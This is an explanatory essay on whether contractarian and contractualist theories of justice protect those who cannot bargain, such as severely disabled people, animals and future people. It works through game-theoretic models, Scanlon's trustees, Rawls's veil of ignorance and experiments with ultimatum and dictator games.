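Silvers and Francis think the trouble comes from picturing the social contract as a bargain. No contract can settle what to do in every circumstance, so even hard bargainers rely on each other's good faith. The less people trust each other, the more negotiation and enforcement they need. People who can't bargain can still trust others. Small children and most people with reduced cognitive capacities, for example, notice when someone is unreliable. Silvers and Francis leave out only those who can't respond to others at all, such as people in a deep coma.

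The best self-interested argument for including the powerless is about reputation. A trader who keeps a promise to a rich customer may just want to keep the customer. If he also keeps his promises to someone who can neither reward nor punish him, onlookers have better evidence that he is reliable, and more reason to deal with him. His return comes from the onlookers rather than the person he helped, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Silvers and Francis extend the argument to animals. They expect most people to avoid doing business with a man who whips his starved carthorse after it falls.

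Kindness to the powerless could help what Gauthier calls constrained maximizers recognise each other, but only if cheats find it harder to be kind. Suppose looking after an elderly neighbour lowers a person's utility by 2 and a good reputation raises it by 10. A cheat gains at least as much from the reputation as an honest person does, so he will look after his neighbour too, at least while people are watching, and they can't use kindness to tell the two apart. Kindness is better evidence if it is hard to fake for years, as it may well be. But then onlookers are looking for real sympathy, and the argument assumes that some people already have it.

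Beaudry (2021), in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, calls this the best contractarian case for including people with severe intellectual disabilities, but he doubts that it uses "trust" in the same sense throughout. The trust that keeps trade going may be little more than an expectation about how others will behave, much as Beaudry can "trust" a purse to disappear from a busy metro platform. The trust between a disabled woman and her carer may involve much more. The argument works only if trust of this fuller kind helps to produce the trust that trade depends on. It sometimes might, but a slaughterhouse owner can kill animals for a living and still have an excellent reputation among his customers.

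Eriksson adds that people can be trusting without being disabled, and that disabled people vary in how trusting they are as much as anyone else. She doubts that the others would gain more from the extra trust than they would give up to support disabled people. Silvers and Francis could reply that she is still weighing gains and losses as a bargainer would, while the contractors they describe care about other people. This is a fair reply, but it means their theory doesn't start from self-interest.

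Other suggested contributions are even easier to replace. One suggestion is that severely disabled people create jobs for carers, but Beaudry answers that another industry could create as many. If we think that caring for someone is a better use of a worker's time than making yoga mats, we already believe that the person matters. Another suggestion is that disabled people repay their carers with love. Eriksson objects that a disabled person's survival would then depend on keeping her carer feeling loved, while the carer could mistreat her and lose nothing.

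Some philosophers count obeying the law, or leaving others in peace, as a contribution. Almost everyone can contribute in this way. But self-interested people will give something in return for a person's restraint only if that person could do some damage, and the people who need the most help are usually the least able to harm anyone.

### Protection through somebody else's affection

*Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* (Cohen 2008) distinguishes two kinds of moral standing. A being has primary standing if it can agree to restrain itself in return for others' restraint. It has secondary standing if people who can make such agreements agree to protect it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If she accepts and later hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob.

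This differs from protecting an animal because it is useful to people. Cohen suggests that people may owe nothing directly to the Gila monster, a lizard whose saliva yields compounds for treating diabetes. Contractors could still forbid anyone to destroy Gila monsters needlessly, but they would do so for the sake of human patients.

Under the bargaining formula, Bob can secure protection for Rosko only if it is worth more to him than it costs Jane. Suppose Bob and Jane can gain 20 by working together, so that each gets 10. Rosko's safety is worth 4 to Bob, and respecting it costs Jane 2. With the protection included, the surplus is 22 and each gets 11. But if respecting Rosko's safety costs Jane 6, the surplus falls to 18, and both do better without the protection. The calculation leaves out Rosko's own suffering. Cohen accepts that an animal goes unprotected if its advocates have too little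 bargaining power.

Julia Tanner objected in 2013 that secondary standing depends on what the contractors happen to care about. They may protect dogs but not pigs, and even dogs only when this doesn't conflict with their other interests. Eriksson makes a similar point about disabled people. Most disabled children have parents who love them, but parents die, and not every disabled adult finds a friend or partner to take their place. Cohen doesn't deny that the results are contingent. He expects contractors to favour humans, and says their agreement can change as they and their circumstances do.

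Many contractarians would not let Bob make his demand because, like Gauthier, they assume that bargainers take no interest in others' welfare. Donald Hubin objected in 1991 that real people do care about each other, so they may have no reason to comply with terms drawn up for people who don't.

Susan Dimock replied in 1999 that if a bargain takes account of people's affections, others can exploit those affections. The example of Rosko supports her point. Bob ends up with 11, but 4 of that is the value he places on his dog's safety, so he has given up 3 of the 10 he would otherwise have received, and Jane is better off because he loves his dog. Dimock thinks this is a particular problem for women, whom most cultures train from childhood to put other people's wellbeing first.

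If love counts in the bargain, hatred is hard to exclude. Suppose Jane enjoys tormenting dogs and would lose 5 by stopping. Rosko's safety is worth only 4 to Bob, so the bargain leaves Rosko unprotected. Rawls and Gauthier regard feelings such as envy and spite as irrational because they get in the way of cooperation, but Anita Superson points out that a theory that ignores such common feelings applies to far fewer people. Moehler's theory allows for these feelings. Secondary standing therefore helps beings that contributors love, does little for those they ignore, and could leave those they hate worse off than if nobody's feelings counted.

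### Vanderschraaf's Provider–Recipient game

Vanderschraaf rejects secondary standing because it makes justice depend on favouritism. His own answer starts from a gap in the usual theory, under which people who keep to mutually beneficial rules can expect others to do the same for them, and people who break the rules can expect to lose the benefits. The theory doesn't cover somebody who can't do anything, and so neither keeps the rules nor breaks them. Vanderschraaf (2011) argues in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* that critics have filled this gap with a "Contribution Requirement", under which only contributors receive a share, and that the theory can do without it.

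In *Strategic Justice* (2019), he uses a game to show how. As Eriksson sets it out, the members of a community meet in pairs over an indefinite number of periods and change partners each time. Chance assigns the roles:

- A *provider* produces a good and decides how much of it to offer her partner.
- An *active recipient* can accept the offer, or reject it and so destroy the good for both of them.
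- An *inactive recipient* can do nothing and gets whatever the provider chooses to give.

Most people play all three roles at different times, but some may be inactive all their lives.

Members start out innocent and become permanently guilty if they ever offer an innocent partner less than half of the good. Providers offer half to anyone innocent and nothing to anyone guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one, however generous. If everyone follows these rules, everyone stays innocent and every recipient gets half. This includes people who have never provided anything, who are innocent because they have never had a chance to do wrong.

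An invented numerical example shows why a selfish provider would comply. Suppose the value of a share is the square root of its size, so the whole good is worth 1 and half of it is worth 0.71. Each member is a provider in half of the periods, an active recipient in a quarter, and an inactive recipient in a quarter. A provider's partner is equally likely to be active or inactive.

| What providers do | Average payoff per period |
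|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.50 |
| Share only with active recipients | 0.60 |
| Share with everyone | 0.71 |

Sharing with everyone works as insurance, because half a good in every period is worth more than a whole good in some periods and nothing in others. A provider who keeps everything when her partner is inactive gains 0.29 once. After that, she gets something only in periods when she provides for an inactive partner, for an average of 0.25 a period. Sharing is therefore better for her if the chance of another period is at least about 0.39.

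Vanderschraaf also considers a harder case, in which a member's partner is inactive every time she provides. He finds that she still does better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under a rule of sharing only with active recipients if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time. The square-root values give the same figure for someone who provides whenever she is active. Under universal sharing she gets 0.7071 in every period. Under the narrower rule she gets 1 when active and nothing when inactive, so that rule is better for her only if she is active more than 70.71% of the time.

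Eriksson thinks this is the wrong case to test, because the threshold concerns contributors who are sometimes helpless, while the objection concerns people who are helpless nearly all the time. If others can identify those people, contributors can instead share with everyone except the permanently inactive. A provider who meets such a person then keeps 1 instead of 0.71, and still gets her half whenever she is temporarily inactive.

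### The Mutual Aid Game

A simpler game by Sugden makes it easier to see what contributors would lose. He based it on a custom from before the welfare state, when some British workers took up a collection if one of them was too sick or injured to work. In each period, one randomly chosen worker is sick and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers in good standing receive help. They lose their good standing if they fail to contribute to someone who has it, and regain it the next time they make a required contribution. Sugden represents Vanderschraaf's idea by adding a few workers who can never contribute but always count as in good standing.

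Suppose there are ten workers, two of whom can never contribute, and each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick worker. When a contributor is sick, the other seven contributors give her a total of 21. This happens in one period out of ten, and in the other nine she pays 1:

0.1 × 21 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

If the contributors leave out the other two, she pays in only seven periods out of ten:

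0.1 × 21 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.4

Without the custom she would get 0. Each of the two who can't contribute gets 0 if excluded and 2.4 a period if included, since eight people give when one of the two is sick.

A rule that includes everyone is stable against individual defection. A contributor who refuses to help a disabled colleague saves 1 but loses her good standing, so if she is sick in the next period, she gets nothing instead of 21. She does better to help as long as the chance of another period is at least about 0.45. But all eight contributors would gain 0.2 a period by agreeing to exclude disabled colleagues. This would lower the total payoff for the ten workers from 14.4 to 11.2, but self-interested contributors care only about their own payoffs.

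The number of people who can't contribute also matters. The last column shows how likely another period must be for inclusion to be stable.

| Workers out of ten who can never contribute | Contributor's average, all included | Contributor's average, others excluded | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
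| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | None is high enough |

With six, contributors gain nothing from the custom unless they exclude the others. Vanderschraaf worries that without a Contribution Requirement his theory might include too much, since its rules could extend to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. This result eases that worry, because on these numbers self-interest would stop the rules from extending to any large group with needs as great as the contributors' own. Farm animals far outnumber people, so they would be among the least likely to benefit.

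Sugden agrees that a rule of helping everyone can be stable, but he denies that the relationship between people who can give help and people who can't is mutually advantageous. He imagines mutual aid starting with pairs of people, like Hume's two farmers who help each other with the harvest, and then spreading. On this account, someone who can give help would never make such an agreement with someone who can't.

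He thinks the rule could come to include them in another way. Once people are used to the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute, it is a small step to a rule that everyone should contribute *if they can*. It would also be inhumane to deny people such important insurance because of something that isn't their fault. After the rule has changed, self-interest gives everyone a reason to follow it, and people come to feel that they ought to. This is a plausible account of how decent customs arise, but it relies on either habit or humanity to move people from the 1.4 rule to the 1.2 rule.

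Eriksson asks the same question about punishment. The folk theorem implies that self-interested people can sustain almost any behaviour with suitable punishments, so being able to sustain this one doesn't show that they would choose it. She also thinks Vanderschraaf is inconsistent, because he criticises Gauthier for building property rights into the starting point of the bargain but makes a moral assumption himself when he requires contributions only from those who can make them.

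She does suggest one self-interested explanation: over the course of evolution, identifying the permanently helpless may have used more resources than sharing with everyone. In the example, contributors do worse by excluding the two workers if identifying and keeping track of them lowers each contributor's payoff by more than 0.2 a period. This could explain why people have generous intuitions. The helpless have much less protection where they are easy to identify, and Eriksson thinks people with permanent and severe disabilities usually are.

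### Possible, guaranteed or probable

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three objections as one. In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) distinguishes the claims that such a theory *cannot* protect the vulnerable, that it does not *guarantee* their protection, and that it *probably* won't protect them.

Both games show selfish people sustaining a rule that burdens them and benefits people who can do nothing in return, and one such example is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible. Critics sometimes give the games too little credit for this result, since it's easy to assume the opposite.

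Van Schoelandt concedes that the theory can't offer a guarantee, and says its defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. They can point out that no moral theory ensures that people will behave well. But critics who think justice requires equal concern for everyone in every relevant situation want a theory that implies excluding the powerless is wrong, not one that ensures nobody does it. A Kantian can say that neighbours who abandon a disabled child have done wrong. By contrast, someone who identifies justice with whatever rules benefit contributors has no grounds to object if contributors in the Mutual Aid Game agree to exclude the two workers.

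It remains unclear how likely inclusion is, and Van Schoelandt proposes studying which conditions make it more or less likely. The theory easily explains why people keep their rights while they are asleep, since everyone sleeps and wakes up able to cooperate again. The examples here suggest that inclusion is also more likely where few people are permanently helpless, where it is hard to tell who they are, and where contributors face a real risk of becoming helpless themselves. Affection also helps, and Van Schoelandt notes that Vanderschraaf's definition of justice as mutual advantage doesn't require people to be egoists, though the more an explanation relies on their concern for others, the less it shows about what self-interest can achieve.

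Even reliable protection might be given for the wrong reason. Van Schoelandt mentions this complaint but sets it aside, while Beaudry presses it, objecting that these arguments give severely disabled people only a derivative or contingent status. Sugden would answer that if everyone follows the rule and feels obliged to follow it, there is nothing more to ask for. But if the other eight changed the rule, the two workers would each lose 2.4 a period, and if their only claim came from the rule, they would have no claim left.

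## Contractualism and trustees for those who cannot bargain

If the eight contributors in the Mutual Aid Game agree to stop helping the two workers who can't contribute, a contractualist, unlike a contractarian, can say that the eight have wronged them. She asks whether the eight could justify the new rule to those two, and it doesn't matter to her that the two have nothing to offer in return.

### Scanlon's test

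Scanlon set out the best-known version of contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it would violate principles "that no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. He asks what people could reasonably reject rather than what they would accept, because self-sacrificing people might accept terms that are very bad for them.

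Jussi Suikkanen explains in *Contractualism* that we apply the test by working out how people would live under each possible set of principles and finding the person with the strongest objection to each set. That person can reasonably reject the set if there is an alternative to which nobody has an equally strong objection. Objections have to be personal, so people can't add their objections together.

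In Scanlon's example, equipment in a television transmitter room has fallen on a man called Jones during a World Cup final and is giving him extremely painful shocks. His rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Suppose the shocks are a loss of 100 for Jones, and the interruption is a loss of 1 for each of ten million viewers. A utilitarian compares 100 with the viewers' total loss of ten million and leaves Jones where he is. Scanlon compares Jones with one viewer at a time. Jones's objection to waiting is a hundred times stronger than any viewer's objection to missing part of the match, so he can reasonably reject a principle that lets the broadcast continue, and no viewer can reasonably reject one that requires the rescue.

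Jones's bargaining power plays no part in this, and Bob's doesn't affect what Ann owes him. Ann can make 100 alone, and Bob adds only 6 but needs 10 to live. Under Scanlon's test, Ann can object to a principle that requires her to feed Bob because it leaves her with 96 instead of 100, but Bob has a plainly stronger objection to a principle that lets her refuse, because he would die. She therefore owes him the 10, and would still owe it if he added nothing.

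Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls this kind of justification interactive, because whether one person has sufficient reason to reject a principle depends on the reasons other people have for wanting it. He contrasts it with the theories of Gauthier and Gerald Gaus, in which other people's reasons affect what a person must accept only if he cares about those people or their behaviour is likely to affect him. Interactive justification protects the weak better, but it can require a great deal of everyone else. Elizabeth Ashford argues that it leads to an extremely demanding duty to help people in need, and Scanlon accepts that it seems to require more than many of our considered moral judgments do.

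### Which beings the test covers

Anyone who applies the test has to know whose objections to consider. In his 1998 book, Scanlon discusses five possible answers, each narrower than the one before:

- everything that has a good, meaning that things can go better or worse for it
- beings that are also conscious and can feel pain
- beings that can also judge some things to be better than others, and adjust their beliefs and intentions to fit
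- beings that can also reason about right and wrong
- beings with all these abilities with whom it benefits us to enter a system of mutual restraint

A bargaining theory like Gauthier's covers only beings we benefit from cooperating with. Scanlon also bases morality on agreement, but he rejects this limit. He thinks our reason to be moral is the value of living with others on terms we can justify to them, and we can have this reason even when they are unable to help or harm us. The limit would make sense if our reason were instead the benefit we get from other people's restraint.

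Contractualism therefore covers Hume's weak creatures, since they can reason and could ask us why we take their property. It also covers people born centuries from now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone planning a power plant that will leak radiation and harm future people. Nobody can bargain with them, but the planner can still ask whether they could reasonably reject a principle that allowed her to build it. Digital minds that can weigh reasons would presumably count too, even after they became obsolete.

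Infants, some people with severe cognitive disabilities, and most or all animals are harder to include. Suikkanen explains that having a reason to object seems to require being able to judge how strong one's reasons are and to make the objection. A hen can do neither. People who care about hens could object on their own behalf, but then hens would matter only because those people care about them, as Rosko did in Bob's contract with Jane.

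### What a trustee may object to

Scanlon instead imagines a trustee who raises objections on behalf of a being that can't raise its own. The trustee may appeal to whatever is bad for that being, such as pain, injury or hunger. She objects for that being's sake, not because its suffering upsets her, and she has nothing to offer the others in return for their agreement.

Scanlon thinks infants clearly fall within the test, because infancy is normally a stage in the life of someone who will be able to judge and object. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never have these abilities, but he holds that being born to human parents is a strong reason to give them the same status as other humans. He denies that this is mere prejudice in favour of our own species. We justify an action to such a person by asking what she could reasonably reject if she were able to understand the question.

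Scanlon leaves the status of animals open. We could give them trustees too, so that a farmer who tortures a hen wrongs the hen. Or we could say that his conduct falls under a part of morality separate from what we owe to each other. Scanlon believes that an animal's pain gives us a reason to prevent it, and that ignoring this reason is a moral fault even if we don't owe it to the animal to act. On that second view, the farmer acts badly but doesn't owe anyone a justification.

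The appeal to human birth protects the people it is meant to protect, but it is a weak point in the theory. Suppose a person and a chimpanzee have similar mental abilities and suffer equally from the same treatment. Scanlon gives the person a trustee but leaves the chimpanzee's case undecided. He treats them differently because of how the person is related to us, even though both could object to the same things.

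### Rawls's veil of ignorance

Rawls includes weaker parties in another way, by limiting what the people who choose principles can know. In his "original position", they choose their society's basic rules from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their wealth, sex, race, talents and values. Each wants to do well but doesn't know which person she will turn out to be, so she has to consider how the rules would treat everyone. Rawls thinks they would allow inequalities of wealth only if these make the worst-off group as well off as possible, a rule he calls the difference principle.

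The self-interested case for insuring people disabled from birth ran into the problem that everyone else already knew they were not among them. A veil of ignorance could hide that knowledge, and someone who might turn out to be disabled from birth would have a strong reason to include such people in the scheme.

But Rawls doesn't use the veil in this way, because he sets aside the most severe disabilities by assuming that everyone represented behind it is a "fully cooperating" member of society over a complete life. He thinks a theory should deal with the basic case first and extend to harder cases later. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, points out that this order conflicts with Rawls's view that principles are legitimate only if they are justifiable to everyone subject to them. People who can't cooperate will live under the resulting institutions, yet nobody in the original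 position represents them. We can't infer what people who can't produce anything would choose from what productive people would choose for themselves.

### Rowlands on hiding species

The British philosopher Mark Rowlands argued in the late 1990s that Rawls's veil of ignorance should also hide species and rationality. Rawls hides wealth and talent because they are undeserved, and Rowlands thinks nobody earns their species or intelligence either.

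Suppose one farming rule gives people a wellbeing of 60 and hens 5, while another gives people 58 and hens 20. A chooser who knows she is human picks the first rule. If she might turn out to be a hen and, like Rawls's choosers, judges each rule by its worst outcome, she picks the second.

One objection is that only a rational being can choose principles, so whoever is choosing already knows that she isn't a hen. Rowlands can answer that the chooser has to be rational while she chooses, but the being she is choosing for doesn't. Rawls already describes his choosers as representatives of other people. If species is hidden from them too, each chooser becomes a trustee for every being she might represent.

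Stark's reading of Rawls suggests a more serious difficulty, although she isn't writing about Rowlands. She denies that undeserved traits must be morally irrelevant. A person's inability to work is undeserved, but it affects what others owe her because it puts her in a different position in a cooperative society. Species could be relevant in a similar way. This gives us a reason to treat hens differently from people, since a hen has no use for a vote or a school. But Rowlands needs to claim only that we shouldn't ignore what happens to hens, and the difference in species gives us no reason to ignore it.

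Extending the difference principle to animals would also make it far more demanding. The worst-off beings might be starving wild animals, and choosers who thought only about the worst position would put those animals' needs ahead of every human need. Rowlands could avoid this by having the choosers decide less cautiously, but he would then have to justify that way of deciding.

### Stark's two-stage contract

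Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, makes a smaller change to Rawls. Rawls's theory has several stages, in which people choose general principles, then a constitution, then ordinary laws. According to *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, Nussbaum reads Rawls as leaving out people with cognitive disabilities until the stage of ordinary laws. Stark would include severely disabled people one stage earlier, when the constitution is chosen.

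Her procedure works as follows:

1. In the original position, the choosers know that they represent people who can cooperate. They adopt the difference principle to govern what contributors receive.
2. When they design the constitution, they no longer know this. Each has to allow for the possibility that she represents someone too disabled to take part in the economy.
3. To protect themselves against that possibility, they guarantee a minimum that covers needs such as food, shelter, clothing and transport. They set it as high as the difference principle allows.

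Some of the people the choosers represent can't understand principles of justice or form a plan for their own lives. Stark says the choosers act as trustees for these people.

Kittay recommends including everyone from the start. Stark thinks the difference principle would then ignore whether people helped to produce the goods and whether they have unusual needs, both of which should matter. The theory would also be open to an objection from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out that some medical treatments barely keep people alive and cost so much that providing them could reduce everyone else to poverty. A principle that always put the worst off first might require providing them. Stark avoids this objection by applying the difference principle only to contributors.

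Her solution still lets contributors' interests limit what the others receive. Suppose the lowest-paid workers do best under a tax rate of 20%, which leaves them with 40 each and gives people who can't work 25 each. Raising the rate to 30% would slow the economy, leaving the workers with 38 and the others with 30. The difference principle rules out the increase, even though the people who can't work are worse off than the workers and would gain more than the workers would lose.

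Stark replies that the rules for producing a surplus have to come first, because nobody can decide how to divide it among people who can't work before knowing roughly how large it will be. She adds that these early decisions are provisional. If the surplus turned out too small to care for disabled people adequately, the choosers could go back and revise the difference principle. The reply is reasonable, but it makes disabled people's protection depend on a prior judgment about what counts as adequate care.

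Her 2009 paper gives a further reason for keeping the questions separate. People who cooperate mainly need protection against exploitation, while people who depend on others need protection against neglect and loss of standing, so a single set of principles may not be justifiable to both. This reason is more persuasive than Rawls's claim that the case of cooperators is simply more fundamental. But Stark's choosers represent only human beings, so her proposal does not cover animals.

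### Who gets a trustee

All these procedures are open to a charge of circularity. Someone could name a trustee for a hen, an oak or a car, and the trustee could object to whatever damages it. To explain why the hen should have a trustee and the car shouldn't, we have to say that what happens to the hen matters for her own sake, which is what it means to have moral standing. If we need to know who has standing before we run the procedure, the procedure can't explain why they have it. Rawls and Rowlands face the same problem when they decide whose lives a chooser might turn out to lead.

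Scanlon has an answer, though it gives the test a smaller role. He now partly regrets the name "contractualism", because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, when he thinks it rests on facts about people's reasons to accept or reject principles. On this view, which beings are owed a justification is also a question about our reasons, and he can answer it without the test. The trustee is still useful, because we can know that the hen counts without knowing how to weigh her interests against the farmer's. Suikkanen describes a similar reply to critics who call the whole test redundant: contractualists need to compare objections to get from each person's complaint to what we ought to do.

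This answer removes the circularity, but it leaves the theory unable to settle disputes about standing. Two people who disagree about whether shrimps count will give them different representation and reach different results, and each will have applied the test correctly. Whoever designs Levine and colleagues' bargaining system faces the same choice when deciding whom to include.

Nicholas Southwood tries to rely less on moral assumptions. As Cook explains, he derives morality from the way ideal deliberators would reason together, and one rule of their deliberation is to consider the interests of everyone affected. Trustees then speak for those who can't deliberate. The car gets no trustee because it has no interests, but people can still disagree about what has interests and whether all interests matter.

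Cook objects that this kind of representation gives people an inferior status. The deliberators respect one another as equals but only take account of what happens to everyone else, which Cook thinks dilutes contractualism with a concern for consequences. He would rather lower the requirements for joining the agreement. An adult and a small child who put away toys together share a goal, take turns and rely on each other, even if the child couldn't describe the arrangement. Cook thinks relationships like this are enough to include children and many disabled people as equals.

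That is an attractive account of how people with very different abilities can owe things to each other, but Cook accepts that it excludes people in a persistent vegetative state and many kinds of animals. Southwood regards the difference in status as a merit, because his theory counts everyone's interests without assuming that everyone can help write the rules. A trustee may be the most that a theory of agreement can offer beings who can't share a goal with anyone.

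### Judging what is good for a very different mind

A trustee also has to know what is good for the being she represents. This is easiest with infants, since adults were once infants and most infants will later be able to tell us what they want. For a disabled adult who can't speak, a trustee can learn from the adult's carers. For an octopus or a digital mind, she may have little evidence. For example, it isn't obvious whether a digital mind loses anything if its owner deletes it and starts an identical copy a second later.

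Scanlon's theory reduces this problem somewhat. In his test, objections count if they rest on generic reasons, which anyone in a given position would have, and not on individual tastes. A trustee for hens therefore needs to know what injury, confinement and thirst are generally like for hens, not what a particular hen would enjoy. Research on animal behaviour can give her some evidence of this.

Comparing the strength of a hen's objection with a person's is harder. Suppose that, on a common scale, a farmer would gain 5 from using smaller cages. If one trustee puts each hen's loss at 2, the farmer's objection to a ban is stronger and the test permits the cages. If another puts it at 20, the test forbids them, even though the two trustees might agree on every fact about how hens behave. A utilitarian who adds up suffering needs the same comparison and so faces the same uncertainty. But the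 uncertainty gives a great deal of influence to whoever chooses the trustee, and a real trustee may be less loyal to the hens than an imaginary one.

### Whether animals fit the theory

Appealing to a trustee, even a well-informed one, may seem to be the wrong way to explain why an act is wrong. A utilitarian would say that torturing a cat is wrong because the cat suffers, whether or not anyone could justify it to an imaginary trustee. He can then ask why we shouldn't explain the wrongness of torturing people the same way.

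The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the reply that people can demand justifications from each other, and contractualism explains why it is wrong to fail to provide them. We can't meaningfully justify ourselves to a cat, so it isn't surprising that our obligations to cats have a different basis. This defends contractualism as an account of how people should treat each other, but it assigns our obligations to cats to another part of morality instead of having a trustee represent them.

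Scanlon acknowledges a worry, which he credits to Parfit, that an account of only part of morality may be trivial. If he can assign every case that doesn't fit his theory to some other part of morality, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

In *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, Elmore (2021) rejects the trustee account for animals and for humans who can't make judgments about reasons. He starts from the duties we seem to owe pets because of our relationships with them, and argues that we have general duties to any animal capable of such relationships, whether or not it has one. We would therefore owe moral duties to a stray dog as much as to a pet. But this approach could leave out a creature that feels pain but can't form a bond with anyone.

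The rule against adding objections together can also work against animals. Jones's objection prevailed over those of ten million viewers because it was stronger than any one of theirs. Suppose scientists can save a person's life only by running painful tests on a million mice. If her objection to dying is stronger than a single mouse's objection to the tests, the number of mice makes no difference. Scanlon does let numbers decide between harms of roughly equal seriousness, such as one person's death and many people's blindness. The trustees would therefore have to show that the harm to each mouse is nearly as serious as a human death.

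### The motive that contractualists assume

Contractualists can protect powerless parties because they don't start from self-interest. Ann knows that she can make 100 alone, so she has no selfish reason to accept a comparison of objections that leaves her 4 worse off. The veil of ignorance leads self-interested choosers to fair terms only because Rawls decided on moral grounds what they may know, and Ann has no selfish reason to choose as if she might be Bob.

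Cook observes that Scanlon assumes, or at least hopes, that people want to justify themselves to others, and doesn't derive this wish from anything deeper in human nature or reason. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon says he doesn't see how anyone could go deeper. He finds Kant's attempt to base morality on the conditions of rational agency unconvincing, and thinks Southwood's theory ultimately rests on claims about reasons much like his own. He calls such claims the bedrock on which we must stand, though he adds that "the shifting sand" may be a better description.

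This matters for predicting how capable agents will behave. If Kant's argument worked, every agent that reasoned well enough would find a reason to respect others, even if it had nothing to gain from them. Scanlon thinks we do have good reason to justify ourselves to others, but he has no argument for this from premises an egoist already accepts.

Scanlon's disagreement with Gaus shows how little common ground there may be. Gaus holds that a principle must give every citizen sufficient reason, by that citizen's own standards, to prefer it to having no principle. Scanlon points out that a single person who thinks the needy don't deserve help could then block any duty to help them, and he asks what has become of respect for the needy. But he accepts that the choice between his standard and Gaus's is, in a broad sense, a moral one. Competing egoists might adopt a rule of mutual aid because it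 benefits them, but contractualists give them no selfish reason to care whether they can justify that rule to the people it leaves out.

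## Experiments on how people treat those with less power

Contractualists assume that people want to justify themselves even to those who have nothing to offer them. If human morality instead grew out of bargaining, as a contractarian might suggest, we would expect people to offer less to someone who is less able to refuse, and nothing to someone who can't refuse at all. Economists and psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, mostly with two simple games.

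### With and without a veto

In the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze devised in 1982, one player, the allocator, proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, the recipient. If the recipient accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if the recipient refuses, neither gets anything. A recipient who cared only about money would accept a single coin, so an allocator who expected this would offer one. But the most common offer is half, and recipients often turn down much smaller offers. In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the game in the United States with $10 to divide, and recipients refused at least half of the offers of 30% or less.

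Refusals make generosity profitable. An allocator who offers 30 out of 100 and has an even chance of being refused expects to keep 35 on average, while one who offers 50 can be fairly sure of keeping 50. An equal offer may therefore come from fear of refusal, much as fair demands did well in Skyrms's division game because either player could leave a greedy partner with nothing.

The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, because the recipient has to take whatever the allocator gives. A selfish allocator would give nothing. In reviews of this game, including a large one by Christoph Engel in 2011, the average gift is roughly 20 to 30% of the money. Fear of rejection therefore seems to explain only part of the generosity in the ultimatum game.

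People vary widely around these averages. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, gave 108 first-year students at Maastricht University 100 chips each to divide with a recipient. A chip was worth 0.10 guilders to the allocator and 0.05 to the recipient, so an equal division of the money meant giving away about 67 chips. Half of the students thought the recipient knew about the difference in value. The others thought the recipient didn't, so they could look fair by offering 50 chips and still leave with twice as much money as the recipient.

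The researchers had first asked the students to choose between combinations of payoffs for themselves and a stranger. They classified 65 as prosocial, because these students mostly chose equal and large joint payoffs, and 38 as "proself", because they mostly tried to get as much as possible or to beat the other person. Five fitted neither group. The table gives the average number of chips the students offered.

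| | Recipient knew the chips' value | Recipient didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial** | 59.1 | 55.6 |
| **Proself** | 57.9 | 43.5 |

The proself and prosocial students behaved alike when the recipient could spot an unfair offer. When the recipient couldn't, the proself students cut their offers by a quarter and the prosocial students hardly changed theirs. Van Dijk and colleagues concluded from this and a second experiment, in which recipients were too weak to do the allocator much harm, that mainly proself people use fairness as a strategy. The contractarian's self-interested bargainer is thus a fair description of over a third of these students, but not of the rest.

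Most research on these games comes from Western countries. Van Dijk and colleagues mention that Joseph Henrich's cross-cultural studies found lower offers among the Machiguenga of Peru, so even the equal split may depend a good deal on local custom.

### Taking power away by degrees

The two games are the ends of a scale. In the modified ultimatum game of Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, a refusal multiplies both shares by a factor δ instead of always destroying them. If δ is 0, this is the ordinary ultimatum game. If δ is 1, refusing changes nothing and the allocator is a dictator. Suppose the allocator offers 20 out of 100:

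| δ | Recipient loses by refusing | Allocator loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The recipient's threat shrinks steadily as δ rises. If offers depended only on the threat, they would shrink too, and recipients with no power would get the least.

Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, found that offers fell as power shifted towards the allocator but rose again when the recipient had no power at all. The researchers attributed this rise to allocators seeing the situation differently and feeling responsible for an opponent who could do nothing. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* describes a related result by van Dijk and Vermunt, who found that people in the dictator game felt a stronger obligation to share fairly than people in the ultimatum game did.

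Recipients preferred more power to less and expected it to bring them more money, especially when the alternative was to have none. They would have been right if the allocator were purely self-interested, since Bob's share in his bargain with Ann grew with the damage he could do. But in these experiments, a recipient with a little power could get less than one with none, apparently because even a little power led the allocator to treat the allocation as a bargain.

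This is the best experimental evidence here that human decency doesn't simply follow power. But a typical dictator still keeps 70 to 80% of the money, so it doesn't show that the powerless do well.

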